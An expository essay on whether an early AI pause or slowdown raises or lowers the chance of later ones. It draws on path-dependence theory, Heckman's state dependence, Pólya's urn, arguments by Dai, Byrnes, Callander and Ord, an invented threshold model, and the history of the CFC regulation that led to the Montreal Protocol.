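# Whether one AI slowdown makes later slowdowns more or less likely

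## What the question asks and why repetition alone does not answer it

An AI slowdown is any deliberate measure that makes the development or release of artificial intelligence slower than it would otherwise be. Examples include a company holding back a finished model for more tests and a government limiting how many advanced chips a data centre may buy. An unintended chip shortage does not count. A pause is a slowdown in which a company, a government or several states stop a stated activity for a time. A moratorium is a pause set by a law, a treaty or a formal agreement, usually with an end date. A permanent licensing rule that adds three months to each release is a slowdown but not a pause, because it delays releases without stopping any activity.

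People who want AI slowed disagree about whether to start early. Some expect an early pause to make later ones easier, while others fear that it would use up political support, discredit warnings about AI or waste a lead (the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival). The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are real cases that bear on this disagreement.

### What slows, who slows it, and what comes next

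Work on a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at its time, goes through several stages, and a slowdown measure can apply to any of them. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of data, and it takes the most computing power. Later training includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model's successful attempts at tasks. The developer may then use the model internally well before any public release, for instance to write code for the next model. All of these stages depend on chips, data centres and electricity, which governments can restrict without targeting a particular model. Stopping one stage can leave the others running. For example, a company that postpones a release while its own researchers keep using the model delays public access but may not slow its research at all.

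It also matters who acts. Executives can start or end a company's pause in an afternoon. A government usually needs a statute or an order, and officials to enforce it. Several states need an agreement and some way to check on one another. So the later slowdown may have a different actor and a different target from the earlier one. For example, a company might stop a training run, and two years later a legislature might restrict releases. That sequence is a fair test of the claim that voluntary pauses lead to laws, but it doesn't test whether a company that has paused once finds it easier to pause again.

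"Another slowdown" can mean three different outcomes. Decision-makers may extend the existing pause. They may let it end and begin a new one later, perhaps for a new reason. Or they may replace it with something stronger, such as a permanent licensing law. A single pause could make one of these outcomes more likely and another less likely, since a moratorium with an end date forces a decision about extending it on a known day, while something else has to prompt a new pause. The outcomes are also hard to count. A six-month moratorium that a parliament renews four times could count as one slowdown or five, and a permanent law that removes the need for further pauses would look like a failure in a tally of pauses alone.

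The question itself is a comparison between two versions of the same world. A first slowdown happens in one and not in the other, and everything up to that moment is identical. The slowdown makes another more likely if the chance of a slowdown in some later stretch of time is higher in the world that had the first. (In the world without it, a later slowdown would of course be the first. So the thing to compare is the chance of any slowdown during that later stretch.)

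Two correct counts of later slowdowns can differ because they cover different periods. Suppose a company stops training for six months, and the next slowdown would be provoked by a model with some dangerous ability. The pause delays that model by up to six months. A count up to a fixed calendar date may then include fewer slowdowns than it would have without the pause, but only because the model arrives later. A count up to the point when models reach the dangerous level may be the same with or without the pause.

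### Path dependence

Path dependence means that an earlier event itself changes the chances of later ones. Much of the theory comes from economists who studied rival technologies. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur examined choices between things that yield more to each user as more people choose them, a condition economists call increasing returns. He returned to the problem in a journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), in which buyers choose between technologies that each improve with adoption.

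In the basic case of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, two types of buyer with opposite tastes choose between two technologies. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be of either type. Eventually every newcomer picks the same technology whatever her own taste, and the order in which the early buyers happened to arrive affects which technology that is. Arthur showed that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use the same gauge.

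Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, carried the argument over to political institutions. He took from Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and each has a plausible counterpart in a first AI slowdown:

- Large set-up costs. Once a government has paid for an inspection office, the next measure costs less.
- Learning. Officials who have measured one company's computing use can measure the next company's faster.
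- Coordination. A limit is worth more to each country when other countries adopt a compatible one.
- Expectations. Companies that expect further limits may prepare for them, which makes further limits cheaper to impose.

These are only possibilities, and whether a real pause leaves any of them behind depends on what the pause consists of. Pierson also argued that politics is more prone to this sort of self-reinforcement than markets are, because politicians have short time horizons, political institutions usually favour the status quo, and competition and learning do less to correct mistakes. This self-reinforcement could work against advocates of an early pause by locking in unrestricted development, which is the status quo until somebody slows AI. Each year of unrestricted development adds data centres, customers and jobs that depend on its continuing.

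Economists have disputed how much lock-in matters. Pierson reports that Liebowitz and Margolis considered avoidable lock-in rare, because investors who can see that an option will pay better in the long run have a reason to fund it now. He replied that nobody can patent a political institution or raise venture capital for one. His reply seems right, but the dispute is about whether history leaves people with worse outcomes than they could have had. That is slightly beside the point here, because a first slowdown can change the chance of a second whether or not either was wise.

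Pierson uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which a step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely. The broader sense, which he traces to the historian William Sewell, covers any effect of an earlier event on later ones, and Pierson notes that an earlier step may matter precisely because it provokes a reaction in the opposite direction. The question about slowdowns requires the broader sense, because one of the main worries about an early pause is crowding out, in which a first measure lowers support for a stronger one.

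### The same pattern from a common cause

Even if countries that had slowed a technology once were much more likely to do so again, this would not prove that one slowdown leads to another. Researchers in several fields had noticed that people who have been through some event, such as a spell of unemployment, are more likely to go through it again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave two explanations. The event may have changed the person's preferences, prices or constraints, so that an otherwise identical person who had not been through it would behave differently. Heckman called this true state dependence. Or people may differ from the start in lasting ways that the data do not record, and the past event is only a sign of those differences. He called this spurious state dependence. For slowdowns, a lasting condition such as a cautious public or a rising danger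 might be the common cause of both the first and the second.

Suppose there are 1,000 countries, and a fifth of them are cautious. In each period, a cautious country has a 60% chance of slowing some technology, and any other country has a 5% chance. What happens in one period doesn't affect these chances in later periods.

| | Cautious countries | Other countries | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
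| Number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Slow down in period 1 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| ...and again in period 2 | 72 | 2 | 74 (46% of 160) |
| Do not slow down in period 1 | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| ...but do in period 2 | 48 | 38 | 86 (10% of 840) |

Countries that slowed in period 1 slow again 46% of the time, while the rest slow 10% of the time, even though no slowdown had any effect. The whole gap arises because three quarters of the countries that slowed in period 1 are cautious, compared with fewer than a tenth of those that did not.

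The raw comparison can even show the opposite of the true effect. Suppose the example stays the same except that crowding out is severe, and a first slowdown halves a country's chance of a second, from 60% to 30% for the cautious and from 5% to 2.5% for the others. Of the 160 countries that slowed in period 1, 37 (23%) now do so again. The figure for the other 840 is still 10%. An observer with only these totals would conclude that slowdowns encourage slowdowns.

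A record would be more informative if it showed that countries that had slowed AI once were less likely to slow it later than countries that had not. Fixed differences in how cautious countries are can make repeat slowdowns look common, but they can't produce this pattern, because slowing once can only raise one's estimate of a country's caution. Something would have to have changed, either because of the slowdown or at about the same time.

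Repetition can also come from causes that change over time. Heckman described a model in which a person's chance of experiencing an event drifts at random, whatever the person does. A recent event then predicts the next one better than an old event does, even though neither affects it. The danger from AI and public alarm could both change in this way. Two pauses a few months apart, for example, might both come from a single scare.

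Past events can still have real effects on later ones. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, past work raised the chance of current work among women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for very general forms of lasting difference between women. The effect was weak among younger women. He found that estimates that handled these differences badly "dramatically overstate" the effect of past employment. *A computationally practical simulation estimation algorithm for dynamic panel data models*, a later study of women's employment, compared two statistical models of how the past enters into present decisions. The model that fitted the data substantially better also gave a far lower estimate of state dependence. Real effects and common causes can therefore operate together, and the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on how the analyst models the past.

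The distinction matters for policy, as Heckman illustrated with unemployment. A short-term programme that finds people jobs has lasting benefits if being out of work itself damages later prospects, but the benefits end with the programme if people simply differ in how prone they are to unemployment. Similarly, for someone who wants a strong moratorium on AI in some later year, a small early pause is worth fighting for as preparation only if the pause itself makes the moratorium more likely.

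### The urn and the coin

Longer histories, with ten periods for each country instead of two, do not always settle the matter. In one well-known case, they cannot settle it however many countries and periods there are.

Pólya's urn is one of the simplest models of self-reinforcement. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each period, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Red means that the country slows down and black means that it does not, so each slowdown directly raises the chance of the next. A second model uses a coin whose bias nobody knows, with every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. Someone tosses it once per period, and heads means a slowdown. The bias never changes, and no toss affects any other.

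These are the chances of some three-period histories. Here *p* is the coin's chance of heads, and the integral averages over all possible values of *p*.

| History | Urn | Coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, slow, not | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1−p) dp = 1/12 |
| Slow, not, slow | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1−p) dp = 1/12 |
| Not, slow, slow | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1−p) dp = 1/12 |
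| Slow, slow, slow | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | ∫ p³ dp = 1/4 |

The agreement holds for every history of every length. Take *n* periods with *k* slowdowns. The urn starts with two balls and gains one per draw, so the denominators are always 2, 3, and so on up to *n* + 1, whose product is (*n* + 1)!. The red draws contribute the numerators 1, 2, ..., *k*, and the black draws contribute 1, 2, ..., *n* − *k*, in whatever order they come. The chance of the history is therefore

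k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

If the coin's bias *p* is known, a history of *n* tosses with *k* heads has probability pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the bias is unknown, we average this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that this average, multiplied by the n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways of placing *k* heads among *n* tosses, is always 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + 1) by the number of ways gives the urn's formula.

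Under both models, the chance of a slowdown in the next period is 2/3 after a single slowdown and 1/3 after a single period without one. In the urn model, the slowdown itself makes another more likely, whereas in the coin model it only gives the observer information about the coin's bias.

Starting with one ball of each colour is convenient, but other mixes also work. According to *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021), an urn with a different starting mix behaves like a coin whose bias follows a beta distribution. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can be bell-shaped, lopsided or U-shaped, and the starting numbers of balls are the two parameters. For example, an urn that starts with one red ball and four black ones suits a technology that countries rarely slow.

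Statisticians faced this problem with accidents and diseases long before anyone applied it to policy. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, recount that Greenwood and Yule in 1920 assumed that people differ in their risk, while Eggenberger and Pólya in 1923 assumed that each case makes further cases more likely. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that both assumptions had led to the same distribution of counts. Rockhold and Kilpatrick, who modelled how often people fall ill, acknowledged that their methods could not distinguish a Pólya process from a model in which some people are more prone to illness.

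Histories can still help in other cases, because the match relies on a special property of Pólya's urn. The chance of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, not on their order. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* treats this property as "a stroke of luck" that other reinforced processes mostly lack. Heckman's version of the urn, for example, gains a red ball after a red draw and nothing after a black one. Starting from one ball of each colour, the chance of red then black is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the chance of black then red is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A coin of fixed bias, known or unknown, must give both orders the same chance. Long enough histories could therefore distinguish Heckman's urn from any such coin, and Heckman recommended following the same individuals over time and comparing each with itself.

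But this requires knowing beforehand what form the feedback takes. Nobody knows whether a year without an AI slowdown makes later slowdowns less likely, as in Pólya's urn, or leaves their likelihood unchanged, as in Heckman's. The histories are also short. The textbook's simulations of Pólya's urn take about a hundred draws to settle near a stable proportion, and no AI company or country has a record of slowdowns nearly that long.

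### Evidence that could tell them apart

The two models give different predictions when something outside them decides the first outcome. If someone deliberately takes a red ball from the urn and adds the extra red ball as usual, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, just as if the red ball had been drawn at random. If someone places the coin heads up and counts that as the first toss, the chance of heads on the next toss, averaged over the possible biases, is still 1/2, because nobody has learned anything about the coin.

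This is why chance variation in who slowed first is so valuable. Suppose a lottery had chosen which of the 1,000 countries in the example slowed down in period 1. Cautious countries would make up a fifth of those chosen and a fifth of the rest, so 16% of both groups would slow down in period 2, and the misleading gap of 46% against 10% would disappear. If a first slowdown halved the chance of a second, 8% of the chosen countries would slow down in period 2, against 16% of the rest.

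Governments do not assign technology policies at random, but chance events sometimes have a similar effect. A legislator falls ill on the day of a vote, or an election comes a month before a disaster instead of a month after. Close votes are the most systematic source of such cases. A town where a ban passes with 50.5% of the vote probably resembles a town where it fails with 49.5%, in its caution and in most other respects, so a difference in what the two do afterwards is decent evidence of the ban's effect. The method needs many such votes, and it estimates the effect only for places that were evenly divided. It also works better for referendums than for legislatures, where party leaders count their supporters before they call a vote and a narrow result may owe little to chance.

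AI offers few comparisons of this kind. Only a small number of companies build frontier models, and they watch the same rivals and read the same news, so a scare that stops one may well stop another. Histories of other technologies and experiments on public opinion can supply some of the missing comparisons, though an experiment can change people's survey answers without changing any law.

The other useful kind of evidence is documentary, such as minutes, drafts, budgets, internal messages and sworn testimony. If a second measure copies definitions from the first, relies on inspectors the first funded, or uses data the first required companies to hand over, one can ask whether the decision-makers could have got that specific thing another way. Documents can also show the opposite effect, as when legislators reject a second pause and give the cost of the first as their reason. Papers from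 before a decision deserve more weight than speeches after it, because politicians often cite precedents for things they had already decided to do.

A second slowdown leaves many documents, and so does a failed proposal for one. But if a first pause exhausted its supporters so much that nobody proposed another, there may be almost no record of this effect. A researcher who relies only on documents will therefore tend to miss crowding out where it was strongest.

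## The arguments over pausing AI early

Few people who argue about an early AI pause have evidence that could show whether one slowdown affects the chance of later ones or whether they share a common cause. They argue mostly from how they expect governments, companies and the public to behave. Many agree that AI should slow down at some point, but disagree about whether to pause now and again later, or to wait until AI is both more dangerous and better able to help with the danger.

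### The case for waiting, and the reply to it

Supporters of waiting argue that researchers could use more capable AI to study safety during a later pause. They also argue that countries and companies may tolerate only a few months of pausing in total, so any months used now would not be available when AI is more dangerous. If a pause revealed no danger, it might provoke a backlash. They consider today's models not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause.

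In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models mathematically when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He concludes in the abstract, which also appears in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), that under many settings of his models it is best to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and then pause briefly before full deployment. This plan only works if someone can pause AI at that late stage. If an early pause changes whether they can, the timing of a late pause cannot be decided separately from whether to pause early.

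Supporters of pausing as soon as possible doubt that anyone could stop AI development promptly when the need arose, because it would continue while governments argued. This argument is less convincing for a single country than for several. The US government could probably order a handful of large companies to stop within days and settle the details afterwards. An international pause would need public support, detailed proposals, a way to track chips, and probably a round of failed negotiations before a successful one. Even then, the agreed pause might not start until a year or two after signing. Any practice from an early pause should therefore be most valuable for international agreements, although those are also the hardest pauses to practise.

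The same supporters expect an early pause to greatly raise the chance of another. They say many people dislike AI but never demand that anyone stop it, because they think technological progress is unstoppable. A real pause would show these people that institutions can stop it. The usual reply is that the main obstacle is how few people think AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that this is changing without any pause. Both sides could be right, since people who think AI is harmless and people who think it is unstoppable will both fail to support a pause, though a pause would mainly change the minds of those who think it is unstoppable.

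Setting up inspections and ways of verifying one pause should also make the next easier. But governments could design these systems without pausing AI, so this is a stronger reason to prepare than to pause. It supports a pause only if the pause leads people to build systems they would otherwise have only planned, or if they learn something from running the systems that they did not learn from designing them. Both seem likely to some degree, because officials find it easier to get money for a system in use than for one that might be needed later.

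Another argument is that people generally do things better the second time. Sceptics point to Covid, where scientists learned a great deal but the public may have become less willing to accept the same measures again. Defenders answer that a halt to AI research would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown did. How people remember the first pause probably matters more than the fact that it happened. It will be easier to win support for a second pause if most people think the first was effective, fair and worthwhile, and easier to design one if people can tell which part of the first worked.

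One participant in these discussions thinks an early pause is about equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a later one. It might lower the chance because a pause by one country could let China catch up, and because powerful companies could argue, probably correctly, that the pause had done little to reduce the immediate risk.

### Dai's question about a second pause

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, has questioned the assumption behind much of the case for waiting: "Why assume that there can only be one pause?" He was replying to someone who thought a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help solve the problems that the pause was for. They were discussing *Better Futures*, a series of essays about improving the future if humanity survives, which Tremlett (2026) introduced to an online forum in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. Dai was also surprised that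 the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped write the series, preferred to pause after AI reaches human level.

Dai argues that pausing now could make a later pause more likely, by building infrastructure and precedent, and more useful, because the AI systems available by then would be better suited to the work needed during it. He argues that current training methods need enormous amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and that philosophy and long-range strategy provide neither. If developers continue as they are, the AI available during a late pause may speed up mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people much more than careful thinking about what to do. It may even be better at producing persuasive bad arguments than at making progress on such questions.

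Dai adds that later pauses would be much easier if people ended the first one only after they had learned to build aligned AI (AI that reliably does what its developers intend) that was also competent at philosophy and strategy. That is plausible, but such a pause may have to last for years, so the argument gives little support to the idea that a company which stops training for two weeks will find it easier to stop again. Dai also accepts that if people have the "willpower" for only one short pause, it is unclear when they should use it.

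The other participant replied that he normally thinks of pausing as spending from a limited supply of gambling chips. He thought this was reasonable for anyone who worries that irresponsible developers will catch up, or that people alive today will lose years of life while they wait for AI's benefits. He accepted that a pause today might make another more likely, but he feared it would make another less likely if people saw no concrete results. He thought a pause shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, but he still supported efforts to bring a pause closer because he thought the world might well need one by then.

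The idea that pauses are in limited supply means different things for unilateral and joint pauses. When one company or country pauses alone, it uses up its lead, and a month of lead used early is largely gone. When all the main developers pause together, none of them falls behind another, so the lead sets no limit. Political patience might run out instead, but nothing obvious limits it to a few months, and a frightening event can increase it overnight. Much of the intuition that pauses are scarce seems to come from unilateral pauses, and it doesn't automatically apply to international ones.

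### A pause with nothing to show

The worry that a fruitless pause would discredit the next one predates this exchange. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argued that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, would level off before they became capable enough to change the world radically. In the comments, he listed possible effects of a pause in scaling up these models. He noted in its favour that it would be practice for later and that "policy wins beget policy wins", but also that people might learn to associate an AI pause with an overreaction to nothing, which would make the next one harder.

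If Byrnes is right about language models, a pause on them would come before any catastrophe they could cause, and critics would say so, even though some other kind of AI might later prove dangerous. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he basically stands by the post but regrets the word "plateau". He explains that language models might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter. Under this revised view, a pause could look a little more sensible, since the public would see impressive and improving systems.

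Another participant in that discussion thought advocates could protect their reputation by saying beforehand what a pause was for and what would count as success, such as a good deal of new safety research. Outsiders could then describe the pause as time that researchers needed and used, rather than as a panic over chatbots. Byrnes thought it foolish to blame people for preparing sensibly for a danger that does not arrive, but he noted that politicians do get blamed for this and said advocates should plan for it. He seems right. A stated goal helps with people who check whether the researchers met it, but opponents of the next pause can ignore it.

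He also thought, without great confidence, that a pause in scaling would on balance speed up the search for better algorithms, because smaller groups could afford to work at the cutting edge and companies would compete on methods instead of size. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous AI with fewer chips, a later slowdown that relied on counting chips would be harder to enforce, even if people were willing to adopt it.

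What people think of a first pause will depend on when it happens and what it covers. Some pause supporters now accept that a pause in 2023 might have looked pointless in hindsight, but think that one in 2026 would not. The scope of a pause is harder to control than its timing. *We're not ready* describes a world far from prepared for AI that could cause a catastrophe, but still warns against simply campaigning for a pause now. Such a campaign might lead to a "partial pause", in which regulations stop work in some countries but not in others. Governments might also delay only public releases, which some pause supporters consider worse than useless. The public could then judge proposals for a strong pause by their experience of a weak one.

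### The world without an early pause

The chance of a later slowdown will change whether or not anyone pauses early, and people disagree about whether it will rise or fall. Today's chance is therefore a poor baseline for judging the effect of an early pause.

One argument for pausing early is that AI becomes harder to pause as it becomes more valuable. A system that could do most human jobs would be worth so much that companies would lobby intensely against stopping it. Enforcement would get harder too. If research that now takes a team of specialists later takes one person with a good model, inspectors will have more trouble finding people who cheat. Even if a cautious company had stayed ahead in order to stop at the last minute, its executives might persuade themselves that the danger was small, because the lost profit would be certain and the catastrophe only possible.

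Job losses could have the opposite effect by turning more of the public against AI. A month's delay may also cost far more when AI does a large share of the economy's work, but it may avert far more danger too. Nobody knows whether the costs or the benefits of a pause will grow faster, and the outcome depends on what decision-makers believe about each, not on the true values. Those who expect longer pauses later argue that fear drives policy more than lost growth does. They are less confident about what happens once governments see powerful AI as essential to national security.

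Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the political side of this as a race. Officials need time to learn what harm a new technology does and which rules would prevent it. Meanwhile the industry grows and acquires political power, so by the time officials know what to do they may no longer be able to do it. Callander, who works at Stanford's business school, lists four things that determine how many votes an industry can deliver to a politician:

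- Numbers, meaning the votes within the industry and among the businesses that depend on it.
- Message, meaning how sympathetic the public is.
- Money.
- Coverage, meaning where the votes lie under the electoral rules.

His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the enormous market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

The argument is theoretical, and its only evidence is examples. It also supports a pause less than it first appears to, because Callander assumes that people learn about the harms of AI mainly by using it, and that they learn faster when the industry grows faster. A pause that stopped both growth and use would therefore slow officials' learning as well as the industry. A pause on training new models might do better, because people would keep using the existing ones and officials would keep learning from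 them. But the companies would also keep earning money from those models, which would preserve some of their political power.

Callander himself proposes other remedies. Legislators could create a dedicated agency early or assign AI to an existing one, which would protect regulation somewhat from political pressure. They could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and the most appealing public message. If these measures worked, the industry could grow without making a later slowdown impossible. He also notes that the first firms in a market can use their political power against later rivals by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. Leading AI firms might therefore welcome a slowdown that delayed their competitors more than themselves.

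The argument that slowdowns will get easier depends on people becoming more aware of the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, thinks people who are now sceptical about an international agreement assume the dangers will stay abstract and controversial. He argues that if AI progresses gradually, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible. He also prefers a moratorium to a pause. As he uses the terms, development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas after a moratorium society decides whether to resume it. A successful moratorium might therefore make a second one unnecessary, which critics of indefinite pauses regard as a danger.

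Ord's argument depends on the assumption that progress will be gradual. Even if it is, by the time the danger is obvious there may be more developers close to the frontier, with more customers and smaller gaps between them, and each of these changes would make a joint slowdown harder. An early pause might help by giving researchers more time to produce convincing demonstrations of risk. It might also hurt, because each month that passes without the predicted disaster gives people a reason to relax.

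The way an early slowdown ends can also shorten the time available for deciding on another. Suppose developers would normally multiply the computing power of their largest training runs by ten each year, and a rule limits them to doubling it. After two years, their largest runs use four times the original computing power instead of 100 times. If the rule then lapses and enough chips are available, developers can increase computing power 25-fold before they catch up with where they would have been. They might make up much of that gap in a few months, and officials who had expected to watch the danger grow over two years would have to react in those months. Relaxing the limit in steps would avoid most of this.

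### When an early pause helps, in numbers

A small example shows how these arguments fit together. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a later slowdown has a 30% chance if nobody pauses early. After an early pause that people come to regard as useful, the chance is 45%, and after one they come to regard as useless, it is 20%. If *q* is the chance that people regard the early pause as useful, the chance of a later slowdown after an early pause is

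0.45q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.25q

This is greater than 0.30 only when *q* is greater than 0.40.

| Chance that people regard the early pause as useful | Chance of a later slowdown | Change from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 25% | 5 points lower |
| 40% | 30% | None |
| 60% | 35% | 5 points higher |
| 80% | 40% | 10 points higher |

In general, an early pause makes a later slowdown more likely only if the pause's chance of being useful is above (b − l)/(h − l), where *b* is the chance of a later slowdown without an early pause, *h* is the chance after a useful one and *l* is the chance after a useless one. If a useless pause cut the chance of a later slowdown further, to 10%, the early pause would need a chance of being useful above 57%.

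The formula still gives a threshold of 40% if the growing power of the AI industry reduces all three chances by a third, to 20%, 30% and about 13%. Later slowdowns are then less likely in every case. That may be a good reason to want a slowdown now, but it does not make an early pause better preparation for a later one.

The result changes if the early pause affects the trend itself. If an early pause keeps the industry small enough to preserve the original 45% and 20%, while the chance without a pause falls to 20%, even a pause that is sure to look useless does no harm to the later chance. Growing awareness of risk could do the opposite. If the chance without a pause rises to 40% because the danger becomes obvious, and an early pause delays that awareness and leaves the other two figures unchanged, the threshold rises to 80%. (Some of that rise would come from the calendar alone, since the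 delayed awareness might still arrive before AI reached the same level of capability.)

So far the example lets willingness to pause grow or shrink. Now suppose that it may be a fixed stock, enough for one pause and no more. An early pause would then use it up, and the chance of a later slowdown would be zero however well the early one went. If *s* is the chance that willingness really is fixed in this way, and the chance without an early pause is still 30%, the chance of a later slowdown after an early pause becomes

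(1 − s)(0.20 + 0.25q)

| Chance that willingness is a fixed stock | Chance of being useful that the early pause needs |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 91% |
| Above 33% | No chance is high enough |

Even a modest suspicion that the world will tolerate only one pause is a strong reason not to pause early, if the aim is to be able to pause later. The reason is weaker if the limit is on the total length of pauses rather than their number. If people will tolerate 12 months in total and a later pause needs nine, an early pause of three months leaves enough time, but one of six months does not. Anyone who believes the total is fixed should therefore prefer a short early pause, whereas the argument that an early pause provides practice favours one long enough for people to learn something.

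If a late pause is ten times as valuable as an early one of the same length, as claimed, an early pause's effect on the chance of a late one matters more. A six-month late pause would be worth 60 months of early pause, so raising its chance by five percentage points would be worth three early months. A three-month early pause that did this would double its benefit, while one that lowered the chance by five points would cancel its direct benefit.

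Someone who wants to pause now and someone who wants to wait could accept every number in the first table and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about whether pausing uses up people's willingness to pause or helps create it. Dai's exchange suggests that this is the main disagreement, since each participant conceded that the other's conclusion is more plausible under the other's assumption. The remaining disagreement is about *q*, the chance that people will see a pause at the present level of AI produce something useful.

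## Institutions and tools that a first measure leaves behind

A first slowdown may leave behind laws, staff and equipment that make a second one easier, whatever people come to think of the first. A law that restricts something must define it and give an official the power to enforce the limit. That official's agency hires staff, who require companies to report what they make or use. Companies spend money to comply, and a few find ways to profit from the restriction. Legislators who later want a stricter limit may only need to change a number in the existing law, and they already have the data to choose it. The agency's staff and the firms that profit have a reason to defend the limit and perhaps to ask for a stricter one.

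A first measure can therefore make the next one easier to adopt, and it can also change who wants it. *The Green Spiral* (Kelsey, 2014) concentrates on the second effect. In Kelsey's account, a first agreement is usually weak, but it leads some companies to invest in alternatives. A company that has built a factory for a substitute gains from rules that create a market for it, so it stops lobbying against stricter rules or begins to lobby for them. Governments can then agree on stronger measures, which lead to further investment. Her main example is the international effort to protect the ozone layer.

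### From spray cans to a treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and eye damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. When CFCs drift high enough, ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many ozone molecules.

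In March 1978 three US agencies ordered an end to CFCs as propellants in most spray cans. Under the proposed timetable, published by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, companies had to stop making CFCs for this use by 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and stop shipping such cans between states by 15 April 1979. The ban ended a use that was already declining. Many producers had switched to other gases or to pumps, and the US Environmental Protection Agency reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) that releases from aerosols had fallen by about 40%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

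A long lull followed. The chronology in EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) has no entry between March 1978 and September 1987. Officials still made plans, though. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the National Academy of Sciences estimated in November 1979 that CFCs would deplete ozone by 16.5%, and EPA announced in April 1980 that the United States intended to freeze CFC production at 1979 levels. EPA outlined wider controls that October, but this led to hearings about small businesses rather than new limits.

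The ban may have contributed to the lull. It seemed to satisfy public concern about safety, according to *Ozone depletion revisited*, an article written soon after EPA's 1980 announcement. That would be an example of crowding out. But Kelsey reports that interest waned in most countries because early research found no compelling evidence of damage. Europe also lost interest, though it had adopted only weak limits on aerosols, so the US ban is unlikely to be the main cause.

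The ban closed a market to US companies that their European competitors kept. Kelsey argues that this gave the US companies a reason to want international rules. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented US makers and users of CFCs, publicly supported international limits, which annoyed European producers. So the ban may have reduced pressure for further US rules for a few years and then helped produce an international agreement.

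Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985. It required no cuts, but it gave them a place to negotiate, and in 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The table shows what each step required of developed countries. The figures for 1987 and 1990 come from the EPA and *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, and those for 1992 come from *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol*, an official record of the Copenhagen meeting.

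| Step | What it required |
| --- | --- |
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | No CFC propellants in most spray cans |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | No cuts |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFCs down to 50% of their 1986 level by 1998; halons (used in fire extinguishers) frozen from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | No CFCs, halons or carbon tetrachloride by 2000; no methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs down to 25% in 1994 and zero in 1996; no halons from 1994; no carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform from 1996; HCFCs capped from 1996 and zero in 2030; methyl bromide frozen from 1995 |
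| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | HFCs down by 85% by 2036 in most developed countries |

Companies developed HCFCs and HFCs to replace CFCs. HCFCs damage ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs don't damage it at all. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so governments later had to limit them as well. Developing countries had until 2010 to meet the London deadline for CFCs, and under the Kigali Amendment most of them have until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80%.

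Between the Montreal and London talks, companies invested at very different rates. DuPont, the largest American producer, began building commercial plants for substitutes while safety tests were still under way. The chief US negotiator understood that DuPont had spent nearly $250 million by the time the London talks opened. ICI in Britain built a plant costing about £30 million to make HFC-134a, a full substitute. Atochem in France moved slowly. Britain had resisted strong controls in Montreal but supported them in London, while France still held out. The political scientist Markus Jachtenfuchs observed in 1990 that the British government had softened its position only after ICI dropped its total opposition to further cuts.

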